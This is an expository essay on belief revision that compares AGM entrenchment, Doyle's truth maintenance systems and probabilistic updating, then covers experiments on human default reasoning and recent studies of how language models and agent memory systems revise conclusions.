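Gärdenfors (1992), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, distinguishes three kinds of change. In an expansion, we learn something new and add it. In a revision, we learn something that contradicts our old beliefs, so we have to drop some of them. In a contraction, we give up a belief without replacing it, for example after discovering that a measuring instrument was faulty.

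In the AGM model, the set of beliefs K contains everything that follows from its members. Expanding K by p means adding p and drawing all the consequences, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction is harder because logic doesn't determine what to remove. Suppose K contains "the meeting is at ten" and "the meeting is in room 813", and the reasoner has to stop believing that both are true. It can keep the time or the room. AGM contraction takes the largest subsets of K that don't imply the unwanted statement, selects the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share.

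Revision by p combines the other two operations. The reasoner first contracts by not-p, so that nothing contradicts p, and then expands by p:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p,

where ∗ stands for revision and ÷ for contraction.

An entrenchment ordering can do the selecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* sets out five conditions on it:

- The ordering is transitive.
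- A statement is never more entrenched than anything it implies.
- "p and q" is as entrenched as p or as entrenched as q.
- If the beliefs are consistent, the statements the reasoner does not believe share the lowest rank.
- Only logical truths have the highest rank.

The second and third conditions give "p and q" the rank of whichever part is less entrenched. A reasoner who must give up "at ten and in room 813" therefore gives up the less entrenched part, or both if they are equally entrenched. Doyle's program would have given up one of them at random and kept the other.

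The most debated AGM principle is Recovery, under which a reasoner who contracts by p and then adds p again regains all its old beliefs. In one of the Encyclopedia's counterexamples, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that she had a child. When a reliable source later says that she did have one, Recovery requires the reader to believe in the son and the daughter again. This happens because "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter" does not imply that she had a child, so it survives the contraction, although the reader believed it only because of the novel.

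In a truth maintenance system, the novel would be the justification for the beliefs about both children. Once the user withdraws it, both nodes go out, and the later report brings in only "Cleopatra had a child". Recovery can also fail in versions of the AGM approach that store a limited list of beliefs and derive the rest. The problem with Recovery is difficult to fix within the original AGM model. Severe withdrawal avoids Recovery, but if someone believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up at least one of these beliefs would force her to give up the other.

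### Oscar's hat

Gärdenfors used an example to argue that an entrenchment ordering can replace recorded reasons. A reasoner believes that it is raining and that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and so believes that Oscar is wearing his hat. The reasoner then gives up the belief that it is raining. Whether the reasoner should also give up the belief about the hat depends on whether Oscar wears it only because of rain.

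A belief q survives a contraction by p if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. The test uses "p or q" because it follows from p alone, so if it is more entrenched than p, not all of its entrenchment comes from p. The ranks below are one possible assignment for the example, with higher numbers for more entrenched beliefs.

| Belief | Hat only for rain | Hat in any weather |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | 1 | 1 |
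| If it rains, Oscar wears his hat | 2 | 2 |
| Oscar is wearing his hat | 1 | 2 |
| It is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat | 1 | 2 |
| It is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat | 2 | 1 |

The last two statements together are equivalent to "it is raining", so the lower of their ranks must equal the rank of "it is raining". In the first column, "raining or hat" has the same rank as "raining", so the belief about the hat is dropped, while in the second column it has a higher rank, so the belief is kept.

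In a truth maintenance system, the node for the hat has a justification with "it is raining" on its in-list, and the node goes out when the rain node does. If Oscar wears his hat in any weather, the user adds one unconditional justification. A probabilist needs three numbers, say 0.3 for rain, 0.95 for the hat if it rains and 0.05 for the hat if it doesn't. After deleting the evidence of rain, the probabilist gives the hat a probability of 0.32. Changing the last number to 0.9 records that Oscar wears his hat in any weather and raises the probability to 0.915. The user of the entrenchment ordering has to move three of the five statements in the table to record the same fact.

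### Four criticisms of recording reasons

Philosophers distinguish foundations theories, which base each belief on reasons, from coherence theories, which require only that a belief fit with the reasoner's other beliefs. Harman and Gärdenfors took Doyle's program as the prime example of the foundations approach and rejected it on four grounds, which Doyle answered in 1992.

In experiments, people rarely remembered the reasons for their beliefs and often kept a belief after its evidence had been discredited. Doyle replied that a useful program need not copy human habits and can record reasons without being bound by them. He and Michael Wellman had designed a program in 1990 that consulted its reasons only when this seemed convenient. This is a good defence of the program, but it doesn't answer Harman's claim about people.

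**Conservatism.** Harman held that we may go on accepting something until we have a special reason not to, whereas a foundations theorist drops a belief as soon as its support fails. Doyle's answer was to write Harman's principle as a justification. Each node α, when it first comes in, also receives

({}, {"α has been directly challenged"}, α).

With this addition, the belief about Oscar's hat remains after the belief that it is raining is dropped. The meeting at two o'clock would likewise stay in after the program had given up Wednesday. A user who adds such justifications everywhere has a coherence theory and loses most of the benefit of the other reasons, so the user has to choose node by node. Gärdenfors used "conservatism" differently, to mean that a change should be as small as possible, and Doyle's program is already designed to keep changes small.

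Gärdenfors wrote that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and that the benefit is small because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors gave no figures for either approach. A set of beliefs that contains all its consequences is infinite, and checking it for consistency takes exponential time in the worst case, even without quantifiers. The conditions on entrenchment require similar checks because a statement may not rank above anything it implies.

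Even when the user ignores these logical requirements, an ordering can be very large. One way to store it is to rank only the statements that are false in exactly one possible case, such as the last two statements about Oscar, and derive the other ranks from them. This takes four ranks for two basic statements, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. An unrestricted probability distribution grows at the same rate.

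Doyle also considered the user's work, since a new inference corresponds to one new justification but may change many places in an ordering. A fixed ranking cannot express some sensible policies, such as giving up as few beliefs as possible, because the loss from dropping one belief depends on which others go with it. People also rank beliefs by several guidelines at once, such as how recent, specific or authoritative they are. Merging these guidelines is like merging voters' preferences, and Arrow's theorem rules out any fully satisfactory way to do that. Doyle had already objected in *Rational Belief Revision* (1991) that theories like AGM assume too much about the information available to guide a revision. Recorded reasons do not settle conflicts between guidelines either, since Nixon's two defaults still give two legal states.

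Gärdenfors suggested that an entrenchment ordering already contains the reasons, which would make storing them separately superfluous. He considered a definition from Spohn, on which α is a reason for β if the reasoner believes both and "α or β" is no more entrenched than α. A reasoner who gives up α then also gives up β. In the first column for Oscar, the definition correctly makes rain a reason for the hat. But "raining or hat" is also no more entrenched than "hat", so the definition makes the hat a reason for the rain too. Gärdenfors admitted that it allows such circles and hoped for a better definition.

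Doyle raised two more problems. First, if Ann and Bob are both coming, each fact is a reason to think that somebody is coming. But if the two facts are independent and equally entrenched, neither counts as a reason under the definition, because the conclusion survives the loss of either one. Second, an entrenchment ordering cannot represent a reason whose premise is not currently believed, such as a justification from "Ann is ill" to "there will be a video call" while the reasoner believes Ann is well, because everything the reasoner does not believe has the same lowest rank.

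Doyle then tried the reverse translation, ranking α no higher than β if removing all the justifications for β also removes α. This fails for some of his own examples. If α and β are both premises, removing one leaves the other in place, so the rule ranks neither at or below the other. But Doyle lists them as equal, and an entrenchment ordering must compare every pair. Justifications show which beliefs depend on which, but comparing two independent beliefs requires further information. Later work found that foundations and coherence theories are mathematically equivalent, but that does not make them equally convenient to use.

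AGM theorists advise giving up the least entrenched belief, or as little information as possible, guidance that Doyle's backtracking lacked. Yet Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, found that publications on AGM theory and on truth maintenance almost never cited each other. He mentions two AGM proposals that amount to undoing the latest belief first, a wasteful method that dependency-directed backtracking was invented to avoid. He knew of no truth maintenance system that gave up the belief whose loss would remove the fewest others. One program, SNePSwD, let its user partially rank beliefs, and a researcher who worked with it ranked whole categories of statement, which Shapiro thought much easier than ranking statements one by one.

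### Experts and their numbers

The probabilities also need a source. In the early 1980s this was usually an interview with a specialist, whose knowledge the interviewer turned into rules for an expert system. MYCIN, a medical program for diagnosing infections, attached to each rule a certainty factor, a number that worked roughly like a degree of belief. Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, gives an investment rule in the same style: if a client is in the 50 per cent income bracket and studies market trends carefully, there is evidence of strength 0.8 for investing in high technology.

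Doyle reported that experts readily supplied the words of such a rule but hesitated to attach a number such as 0.8. Their answers to a repeated question could vary with the day of the week, their mood or the preceding questions. Designers who noticed the hesitation tried altering the numbers, and most systems performed just as well after changes of up to about 30 per cent. Doyle concluded that the numbers did not mean what they seemed to mean.

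The same result can support the opposite conclusion, because if rough figures are good enough, it matters less that experts can only give rough figures. The witness's report, with a likelihood ratio of 9, raises the probability of the event from 0.3 to 0.79. If the ratio is wrong by 30 per cent in either direction, the probability ends up between 0.73 and 0.83, and most decisions would be the same.

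Doyle proposed replacing numerical rule strengths with exceptions, in rules of the form "A without B gives C". These rules are the justifications of his truth maintenance system, applied to sets of statements. He thought that an expert who gives a rule a strength of only 0.3 knows of many exceptions but has not yet spelled them out. Few experts can list the exceptions on request, so the designer starts with "usually, if A then C", runs the program on test problems, and adds exceptions as the expert objects to its answers. Doyle conceded that this takes more work at first. He argued that the total should be no greater, because designers of numerical systems eventually have to analyse the same cases to improve performance, but he offered no measurements.

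Doyle's argument about explanation is more persuasive. A numerical program can list the rules it applied, but this explains "numbers with more numbers". A program with exceptions can show which assumptions it needed for a conclusion, so an expert who sees a false assumption knows what to correct. If the expert decides that the investment rule should not apply to clients about to retire, in MYCIN someone has to delete the rule and write another. In Doyle's approach, the expert adds a reason that defeats the rule for those clients. The rule still applies to everyone else, and the record shows what changed and why.

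Doyle also admitted that some probabilities cannot be broken down into cases, or would take too much effort to break down. The failure rates in the General Diagnostic Engine are an example, since an engineer may know that one adder in a hundred fails without knowing anything that distinguishes the bad ones. Doyle suggested assuming the likelier outcome by default, or somehow combining reasons with measured probabilities, and noted that nobody had explored the combination properly.

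### Degrees of belief from extensions

To show that his approach loses nothing, Doyle derived degrees of belief from the reasons themselves. Imagine a program that picks one extension at random, favouring smaller ones. Each additional element halves an extension's weight, so the probability of an extension E is

Pr(E) = 2^(−|E|) / N,

where |E| is the number of elements in E and N is the sum of the weights of all the extensions. The degree of belief in a statement is the total probability of the extensions that contain it.

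Doyle's example has four reasons, which we can read as defaults about a meeting. The first is that the meeting goes ahead, and the second is that it does not. If it goes ahead, the third is that it is in room 813, and the fourth is that it is not. Every extension also contains the four reasons, but they affect all the weights equally, so they cancel out.

| Extension | Conclusions | Relative weight | Probability |
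|---|---|---|---|
| No meeting | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Meeting, in room 813 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Meeting, not in room 813 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The meeting goes ahead with probability 1/2 and is in room 813 with probability 1/4. If the defaults about the room did not depend on the meeting, there would be four extensions of equal size, and each of these statements would have probability 1/2.

These answers are as expected, but the method is fragile. Suppose we add a harmless rule that the caretaker goes home early if there is no meeting. The first extension now has two conclusions like the others, so each extension has probability 1/3, and the probability that the meeting goes ahead rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although we have learned nothing about the meeting. The random-worlds method of Bacchus and colleagues also depends on the choice of vocabulary, but it can use statistics. Doyle's formula gives Nixon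 a probability of 1/2 of being a pacifist whatever the proportions of pacifists among Quakers and Republicans. Doyle thought that reasons might be more fundamental than probabilities because one can derive probabilities from reasons, but the derivation works only because his formula supplies weights that the reasons do not contain.

### Cheeseman's defence of probability

Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, took the opposite position, that AI needs no method other than probability for reasoning under uncertainty. He defined a probability as a measure of someone's belief in a statement given particular evidence, and he blamed most objections on the idea that a probability must be a frequency. On that view, a doctor needs records of many patients with exactly the same symptoms to estimate a probability. On Cheeseman's definition, the doctor can use whatever is known and fill the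 gaps with the maximum-entropy distribution, which in simple cases means assuming independence. If later observations disagree with the predictions, they reveal information that was missing.

MYCIN's designers reported an expert who accepted that three observations supported streptococcus to degree 0.7, but not that they supported its absence to degree 0.3. The designers concluded that certainty factors were not probabilities. Cheeseman replied that they had left out the prior, so the expert was right to object to the question as they had put it. If the probability of streptococcus was 0.01 before the observations, the probability of its absence has fallen from 0.99 to 0.3, so the observations are strong evidence for streptococcus, with a likelihood ratio of 231.

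Cheeseman agreed that people estimate probabilities badly, but he concluded that designers should, where possible, build systems directly from data instead of passing the data through an expert. He also accepted that comparisons such as "this is more probable than that" can replace numbers when someone must choose from a fixed list. They are not enough when doing nothing is an option, since the most probable explanation may still be improbable. In the circuit with three multipliers, each of the leading candidates had a probability of only 0.323 after the first measurement, too low to justify replacing a part.

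Cheeseman thought logicians who used defaults were forcing probabilistic reasoning into an unsuitable form. He argued that "all birds fly unless proved otherwise" should be "most birds fly", which is one piece of evidence to weigh with any other. He regarded logic as a safe approximation when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and he accepted default logic for tasks such as leaving negative facts unstated. His account fits the Tweety example well, but not policies such as the Wednesday meetings.

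Near the end of the article, Cheeseman concedes that a program using Bayes' theorem has to keep track of the information behind each conditional probability, much as Doyle's truth maintenance system does. Suppose a program stores only the 0.79 probability of an accident and then receives a second report. If the report comes from someone repeating the first witness, the probability should not change, but the program cannot determine this from the 0.79 alone.

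### Cox's theorem and a counterexample

Cheeseman's most general argument was that any sensible measure of plausibility must be probability in another form. He required that plausibility be a single real number that agrees with logic at the extremes, that a statement's negation become less plausible as the statement becomes more plausible, and that the order in which one considers the evidence make no difference. Richard Cox had argued that requirements of this kind lead to the standard rules of probability.

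Halpern (2011) shows in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* that Cox's result fails when there are only finitely many possible cases. Cox assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A, through some function F. In probability theory, F is multiplication. To show that F must amount to multiplication, Cox needed it to be associative, meaning that F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). The proof establishes this only for numbers that occur as plausibilities in a suitable chain of statements. With finitely many cases, only finitely many such combinations occur, and F need not be associative for any others.

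Halpern's example has twelve cases. For nearly every statement, the measure is an ordinary probability, which gives these values:

- F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11, and F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.
- F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19.

If F were associative, F(3/5, 5/19) would also have to be 3/19. Halpern shifts a tiny amount of weight, δ, from one case to another in a single group of three, so F(3/5, 5/19) is (3 − δ)/19 instead. F is still smooth and increasing, and the plausibilities of a statement and its negation still add up to 1, but no rescaling turns this measure into a probability.

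The theorem holds again if the plausibilities must come arbitrarily close to every combination of values between 0 and 1, but that requires infinitely many cases. Halpern left open whether some other assumption would work when the number of cases is finite, which he considered the most important situation for AI. His counterexample weakens Cheeseman's claim that every rival to probability must break a reasonable requirement, but not Cheeseman's claim that probability is sufficient. Halpern's measure also differs too little from a probability to be an attractive alternative. A truth maintenance system would fail Cheeseman's first requirement anyway, because it uses no numbers.

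### Computing costs

Doyle compared the resources needed to update beliefs by reasons with those needed to update them by entrenchment. The table combines his limits with results for default logic and Bayesian networks. NP-hard means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

| Method | What someone supplies | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic justifications | One record per inference | At most the cube of the number of beliefs |
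| Justifications with out-lists | The same, with exceptions | Exponential in typical systems |
| Fixed entrenchment ordering | A ranking of the beliefs | Exponential in the number of stored beliefs |
| Default logic without quantifiers | Facts and defaults | NP-hard even if each deduction takes one step |
| Bayesian network | A table for each variable | NP-hard |

With a fixed ordering, revision by entrenchment takes more computation than monotonic justifications and at least as much as justifications with out-lists. Doyle argued that if the ordering has to change as often as the reasons do, keeping it up to date must take roughly as much computation as updating the reasons. He had no exact analysis because the AGM theory does not specify how the ordering changes.

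Computing probabilities in a Bayesian network is hard because a network can encode a satisfiability problem, such as a set of clauses with three statements each. Each of the n basic statements gets a node with probability 0.5, and each clause gets a node that is true exactly when the clause holds. A chain of further nodes checks whether all the clauses hold. The probability that the last node is true is then the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. A program that could always compute probabilities quickly could therefore quickly count the solutions to any such problem, which is at least as hard as finding one. Approximation doesn't help if the program must still distinguish a probability of 0 from a very small one.

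Many useful networks are much easier than this. When at most one path connects any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, Pearl's algorithm needs only one sweep of messages in each direction, and the work grows in proportion to the size of the tables. The wet-lawn network has this form. If rain also wet people's shoes directly, there would be two paths from rain to the shoes, and simple message passing could count the same evidence twice. One remedy is to run the calculation once assuming rain and once assuming no rain, then average the results, weighted by the probability of each case. Each additional yes-or-no variable treated this way doubles the work.

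## How people and language models withdraw conclusions

People routinely withdraw conclusions with little apparent effort, while revising beliefs can take a program a great deal of computation. Pelletier and Elio (1997), in *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default*, pointed out that AI researchers appealed to this human skill to justify their theories but used no evidence about it. In a later article, which Ford (2005) quotes, they wrote that default logics entered AI because ordinary people reason by default so cleverly and effortlessly. Psychologists had already begun to collect evidence about how people reason this way, and it doesn't clearly favour either defaults or probabilities.

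### An added condition

The premises "if Lisa met her friend, then she went to a play" and "Lisa met her friend" imply that Lisa went to a play. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* cites a review in which 89 to 100 per cent of adults, depending on the study, accepted inferences of this form. Byrne (1989), in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, showed that an extra sentence can stop people from drawing them. In the Lisa example, which comes from Byrne (1999), *Counterexamples and the suppression of inferences*, the extra sentence is "if Lisa had enough money, then she went to a play". People then resist the conclusion, although it still follows in classical logic because both original premises remain.

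A default-based explanation treats the first sentence as a rule with an exception. In Doyle's notation, the extra sentence adds the second row:

| Node | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa went to a play | Lisa met her friend | Something stopped her |
| Something stopped her | none | Lisa had enough money |

Before the extra sentence, nothing supports "something stopped her", so "Lisa went to a play" is in. Afterwards, since nobody has mentioned how much money Lisa had, "something stopped her" is in and "Lisa went to a play" is out. "Lisa did not go to a play" has no justification, so it is also out, which matches a person who won't commit either way.

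However, this works only because the table's default is that Lisa was short of money. A rule with "Lisa did not have enough money" on its out-list would be just as natural and would keep the conclusion in.

A probabilistic explanation can assume that Lisa always goes if she meets her friend and has enough money, and never goes without enough money. The probability that she went, given that she met her friend, is then the probability that she had enough money. A reader who hasn't thought about money may put this at 0.95, then lower it to 0.6 after taking the extra sentence as a sign that she may be short of money. This account allows for people who still accept the conclusion with less confidence, but it doesn't explain why a sentence about what Lisa does when she has enough money should lower the probability that she has it. To get that result by conditioning, the reader needs a model of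 why speakers mention conditions.

In *Suppression of Valid Inferences*, Chan and Chua (1994) similarly objected that the psychological theories of the time had no principled account of how people interpret the added condition. In *How Knowledge Interferes with Reasoning*, Neth and Beller (1999) attribute suppression to the background knowledge that people bring to the premises. If people read the first sentence as "if Lisa met her friend and could afford it", then refusing to conclude that she went is not a mistake in logic.

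Another kind of added information makes people draw fewer *invalid* inferences. From "Lisa went to a play", some people conclude that she met her friend, which doesn't follow. They do so less often after hearing that she also goes whenever her brother visits, as a second possible cause of the wet lawn weakens the inference to rain. The effect of an added condition also depends on how experimenters ask the question. In one later series of experiments, suppression appeared when the possible answers covered only the first conditional, but not when they covered both.

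### Testing the rules of System P

Pfeifer and Kleiter (2005), in *Coherence and Nonmonotonicity in Human Reasoning*, ran four experiments on three rules of System P: And, Or and Left logical equivalence. They read a default as an ordinary conditional probability, which need not be close to 1. Each rule then gives a range for the probability of its conclusion. If the premises have probabilities x and y, the ranges are:

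| Rule | Lowest | Highest | With x = 0.9, y = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | x + y − 1, or 0 if this is negative | The smaller of x and y | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Or | xy / (x + y − xy) | (x + y − 2xy) / (1 − xy) | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| Left logical equivalence (one premise) | x | x | 0.90 |

When x and y are both 0.9, the lower limit for Or is 9/11, or about 0.82, and the example of the two committees with nine shared members reaches it.

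Pfeifer and Kleiter found relatively good agreement between people's inferences and these limits. Few answers were above the upper limit, which is surprising because earlier research had found that people often judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. However, the test is lenient for some premise probabilities. When both premises of the And rule have probability 0.5, any answer from 0 to 0.5 passes. *Non-monotonic reasoning from an evolution-theoretic perspective* (Schurz, 2005) also reports an experiment in which people's intuitions agreed well with basic System P patterns.

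These results support System P as a description of how people reason, but they can't distinguish a probabilistic reading from one based on normal states, because both lead to the same rules. Cases in which theories of defaults disagree are therefore more informative.

### Exceptions that spread

In 1988 Vladimir Lifschitz published a list of benchmark problems that a default reasoner should be able to solve. Elio and Pelletier gave people such problems in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems* (1993) and continued the work in *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions* (1996). In a typical problem, heavy blocks are normally on the table and heavy blocks are normally red. Blocks A and B are heavy, but A is not on the table and B is not red. The expected answer is that A is red and B is on the table, because an exception to one rule should not affect the other. *Generics and Default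 Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) reports that people often resist such conclusions about an individual they know to be an exception to another rule.

Reiter's logic gives the expected answer because it applies each default separately. System Z draws no conclusion about A's colour, just as it could not conclude that penguins have wings. This apparent defect therefore brings System Z closer to what people do.

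Probabilities can account for either answer. Suppose 90 of 100 heavy blocks are on the table and 90 are red. If the exceptions are independent, nine of the ten blocks off the table are red. If someone has been taking blocks off the table to repaint them, perhaps only five are. An exception in one way is often a sign of exceptions in others, so the people who hesitated may have had good reason to.

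People also seem less sure than logicians that a more specific rule overrides a general one. In one experiment, a conflicting rule about a subclass left participants undecided, although the theories predicted that they would follow the more specific rule. Findings are more consistent for cases where people believe "if p then q" and p, and then learn that q is false. In most studies, they keep p and give up the conditional. Neither AGM's principles nor the probability axioms require this choice, but an entrenchment ordering or suitable probabilities could represent it.

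### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, studied what happens when a belief loses all its support. Their two experiments involved 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, then revealed that these results had been chosen at random beforehand. Participants accepted this, but their ratings of their own ability and their predictions of future success still reflected the false results. In the second experiment, observers who had watched and overheard everything also kept their false impressions.

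A truth maintenance system would mark the belief "I am good at this task" as out as soon as the user withdrew the result, unless the belief had another justification. The participants may have acquired one, because someone who hears that she did well may look for an explanation and remember that friends confide in her. She still has that memory after the debriefing. In the second experiment, a fuller debriefing that discussed how such beliefs persist generally removed participants' false beliefs about themselves.

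Conditioning shows why keeping the belief is a mistake. Suppose a participant initially gives her own talent a probability of 0.5, and the false result, with a likelihood ratio of 4, raises it to 0.8. She then recalls two supporting incidents and gives each a ratio of 1.5. After she discards the false result, the incidents leave her at 0.69. But she went looking for incidents that fitted the result, and would probably have found some whether or not she was talented. Their true ratio is therefore close to 1, and the probability should return to about 0.5. A truth maintenance system would not catch this mistake, because the justification that rests on the memories is still valid.

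### Using evidence about people

Evidence about people matters most when a program is judged against human reasoning. Someone who says "heavy blocks are normally red" expects the listener to draw some conclusions and not others, so a program that draws different ones will misunderstand the speaker. A program that diagnoses circuits is judged by whether it finds the broken part. Doyle's reply to Harman, that a program need not copy human habits, also applies to the debriefing experiments, which found that people are slow to give up discredited beliefs.

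A good fit to human answers also proves little if the theorist can choose the justifications or probabilities after seeing the answers, as both explanations of Lisa's case allow. To test either method as a description of human reasoning, researchers would have to fix these inputs in advance. In *Applied Logic without Psychologism*, Wheeler rejects the idea that logic supplies norms for reasoning as such. On that view, agreement with people is one consideration in choosing a logic for a particular job, and may not be an important one.

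### Language models and exceptions

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human habits of default reasoning. In 2024, Leidinger and colleagues found that models reasoned partly non-monotonically about generics, which are sentences such as "birds fly" that tolerate exceptions. The same year, Wilie and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether models retract a conclusion when a new premise undermines it.

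Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default reasoning, with 20 examples of each. They also used invented words to check that the models were not relying on facts about real animals. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 87 per cent when a premise denied the expected conclusion, 76 per cent when the question added an irrelevant fact about the individual, and 59 per cent when it mentioned that a different individual was an exception. The best models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 96 per cent on the 15 least controversial patterns, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

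The models were much worse at recognising what kind of inference they were making. When asked whether "Tweety flies" follows *deductively* from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", or a similar question, they correctly answered no only 25 per cent of the time. Asking for written reasoning lowered the accuracy of the better models by 11 percentage points on average, often because they started treating "birds fly" as "all birds fly". Laboratories have since released far stronger models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The benchmark problems are still in use, and *DERELAB* (2026) turns Lifschitz's list into generated conversations in which new facts support or break a chain of defaults.

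Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested what models do when a conclusion loses one reason but has another. In one task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In some cases, candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B remains the right choice after the user withdraws the priority. In other cases, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change. The table gives the average accuracy of ten openly available models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on this task and three others.

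| Task | Before the withdrawal | Afterwards, if the answer should stay | Afterwards, if it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Rule-based proofs (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |
| Keeping track of a story (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |

In three of the four tasks, the models were worse at keeping a justified answer than at changing an unjustified one. Ross and colleagues found the opposite in people, who kept a belief after the evidence for it was gone. Some models seem to have treated a candidate's loss of priority as a loss of eligibility. Doyle had warned programmers against the same confusion, treating the lack of a reason for a statement as a reason against it. In a truth maintenance system, B would have a second justification, so its node would stay "in" (believed).

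Brief written reasoning raised the 46.7 per cent figure to 74.5 per cent. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added only about 3 points on average across the four tasks. In cases where the answer should stay the same, further training on a task raised accuracy by 32 to 53 points, depending on the task. But training on the candidate task improved results on the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points, so the models may have learned the pattern of each task more than a general way of checking reasons.

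### Stated probabilities

A model can also state a probability before and after it receives new information. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gives the example of wet ground and people carrying umbrellas, which suggest rain until we hear of a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang used up to 240 pairs of a situation and a hypothesis, each with one sentence that strengthens the hypothesis and one that weakens it. In all 15 model set-ups, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. They usually moved less when the new information was presented as something "someone said" than as something the model "learned", as they should if hearsay is weaker evidence. The data specify only which way each probability should move, so the experiment can't show whether the changes were the right size.

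To check the size of an update, researchers need a correct answer to compare it with. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first tested whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model gives 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B when exactly one of them must be true, someone betting at those probabilities would pay 1.1 for a pair of bets that returns 1. Filbry and colleagues also compared the models' updates with the exact Bayesian answer, using invented protein classes and laboratory tests so that models could not rely on remembered facts. Without a reasoning step, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact answers and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they could also closely approximate answers that have no exact formula.

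This is strong evidence that current models can apply Bayes' rule when given the prior and the likelihoods, but weaker evidence about what they do in ordinary conversation, where nobody supplies these figures. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) read probabilities directly from models trained only to predict text, and found that larger models updated more coherently. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 70B in repeated games and found that its internal updates were about the right size at first but became too small as the games went on.

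Consistency with Bayes' rule can also be too easy to achieve. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the final probabilities given by people, GPT-4o and Claude with those implied by their own stated priors and likelihoods, and found all three close. But about 99 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96 per cent of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model gave the evidence a probability of 0 if the hypothesis was false. With an infinite ratio, any prior above 0 leads to a final probability of 1, so a model that always answers "nearly certain" will closely match Bayes' rule without weighing the evidence.

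### Recording reasons in a model's memory

Many language models now work as agents that carry out tasks over many sessions and keep notes. A note can become outdated when something it depends on changes. Several recent systems handle this as Doyle did, by recording what each note depends on.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their program as a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language. It replaces the labels "in" and "out" with four labels, including one for a memory that needs checking and one for a memory useful only as history. In a test with 100 cases and 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best rival made 29. Most of the gain came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. When Wang and colleagues stopped changes from spreading to dependent memories, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which was not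 statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six earlier memories, so the model usually had access to the relevant facts anyway. The benchmark also supplied the dependencies, so the program did not have to work them out, which is a hard part of the job.

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model has to find the dependencies itself. The paper's program, Tether, is for agents that publish software. A library may pass a security check because a component it uses passed, and the component may have passed because its signing key was valid. If someone later revokes the key, the announcement mentions only the key, so the agent's note that the library passed still looks valid. Tether stores the exact versions that each result depends on. When one of them fails, Tether marks every result that depends on it, directly or indirectly, as unsettled,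 not failed, which matches Doyle's distinction between out and false.

In simulated histories with 2,903 decisions about whether to publish, an agent with an ordinary memory published 62 per cent of the items that had become unsafe because something they depended on had failed. An agent using Tether published 0.3 per cent of them, and made 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that rechecked everything. An agent that discarded all earlier results after any failure was just as safe on these items, but made 32 per cent more checks than the agent using Tether.

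Tether also marks a result as unsettled if anything it depends on has a newer version. In effect, every result has "there is a newer version" on its out-list. Under this rule, Tether withdrew about 10 per cent of the results that were still correct, which required extra checks but led to no unsafe publications.

The agent published a larger proportion of unsafe items when the user mentioned a dependency in a different session from the check. The proportion rose to 9 per cent if the dependency came up before the check and 22 per cent if it came up afterwards, because the model failed to record some of the links. The agent published only 1 of 370 unsafe items when Tether had the whole chain of dependencies, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

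*TRACE* (2026), a system for groups of agents, looks for dependencies that were not recorded earlier. One step proposes pairs of notes that may conflict, and another checks each pair against the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate an itinerary, but a later conversation about train travel does not. A language model makes both judgments, so TRACE can still miss a dependency.
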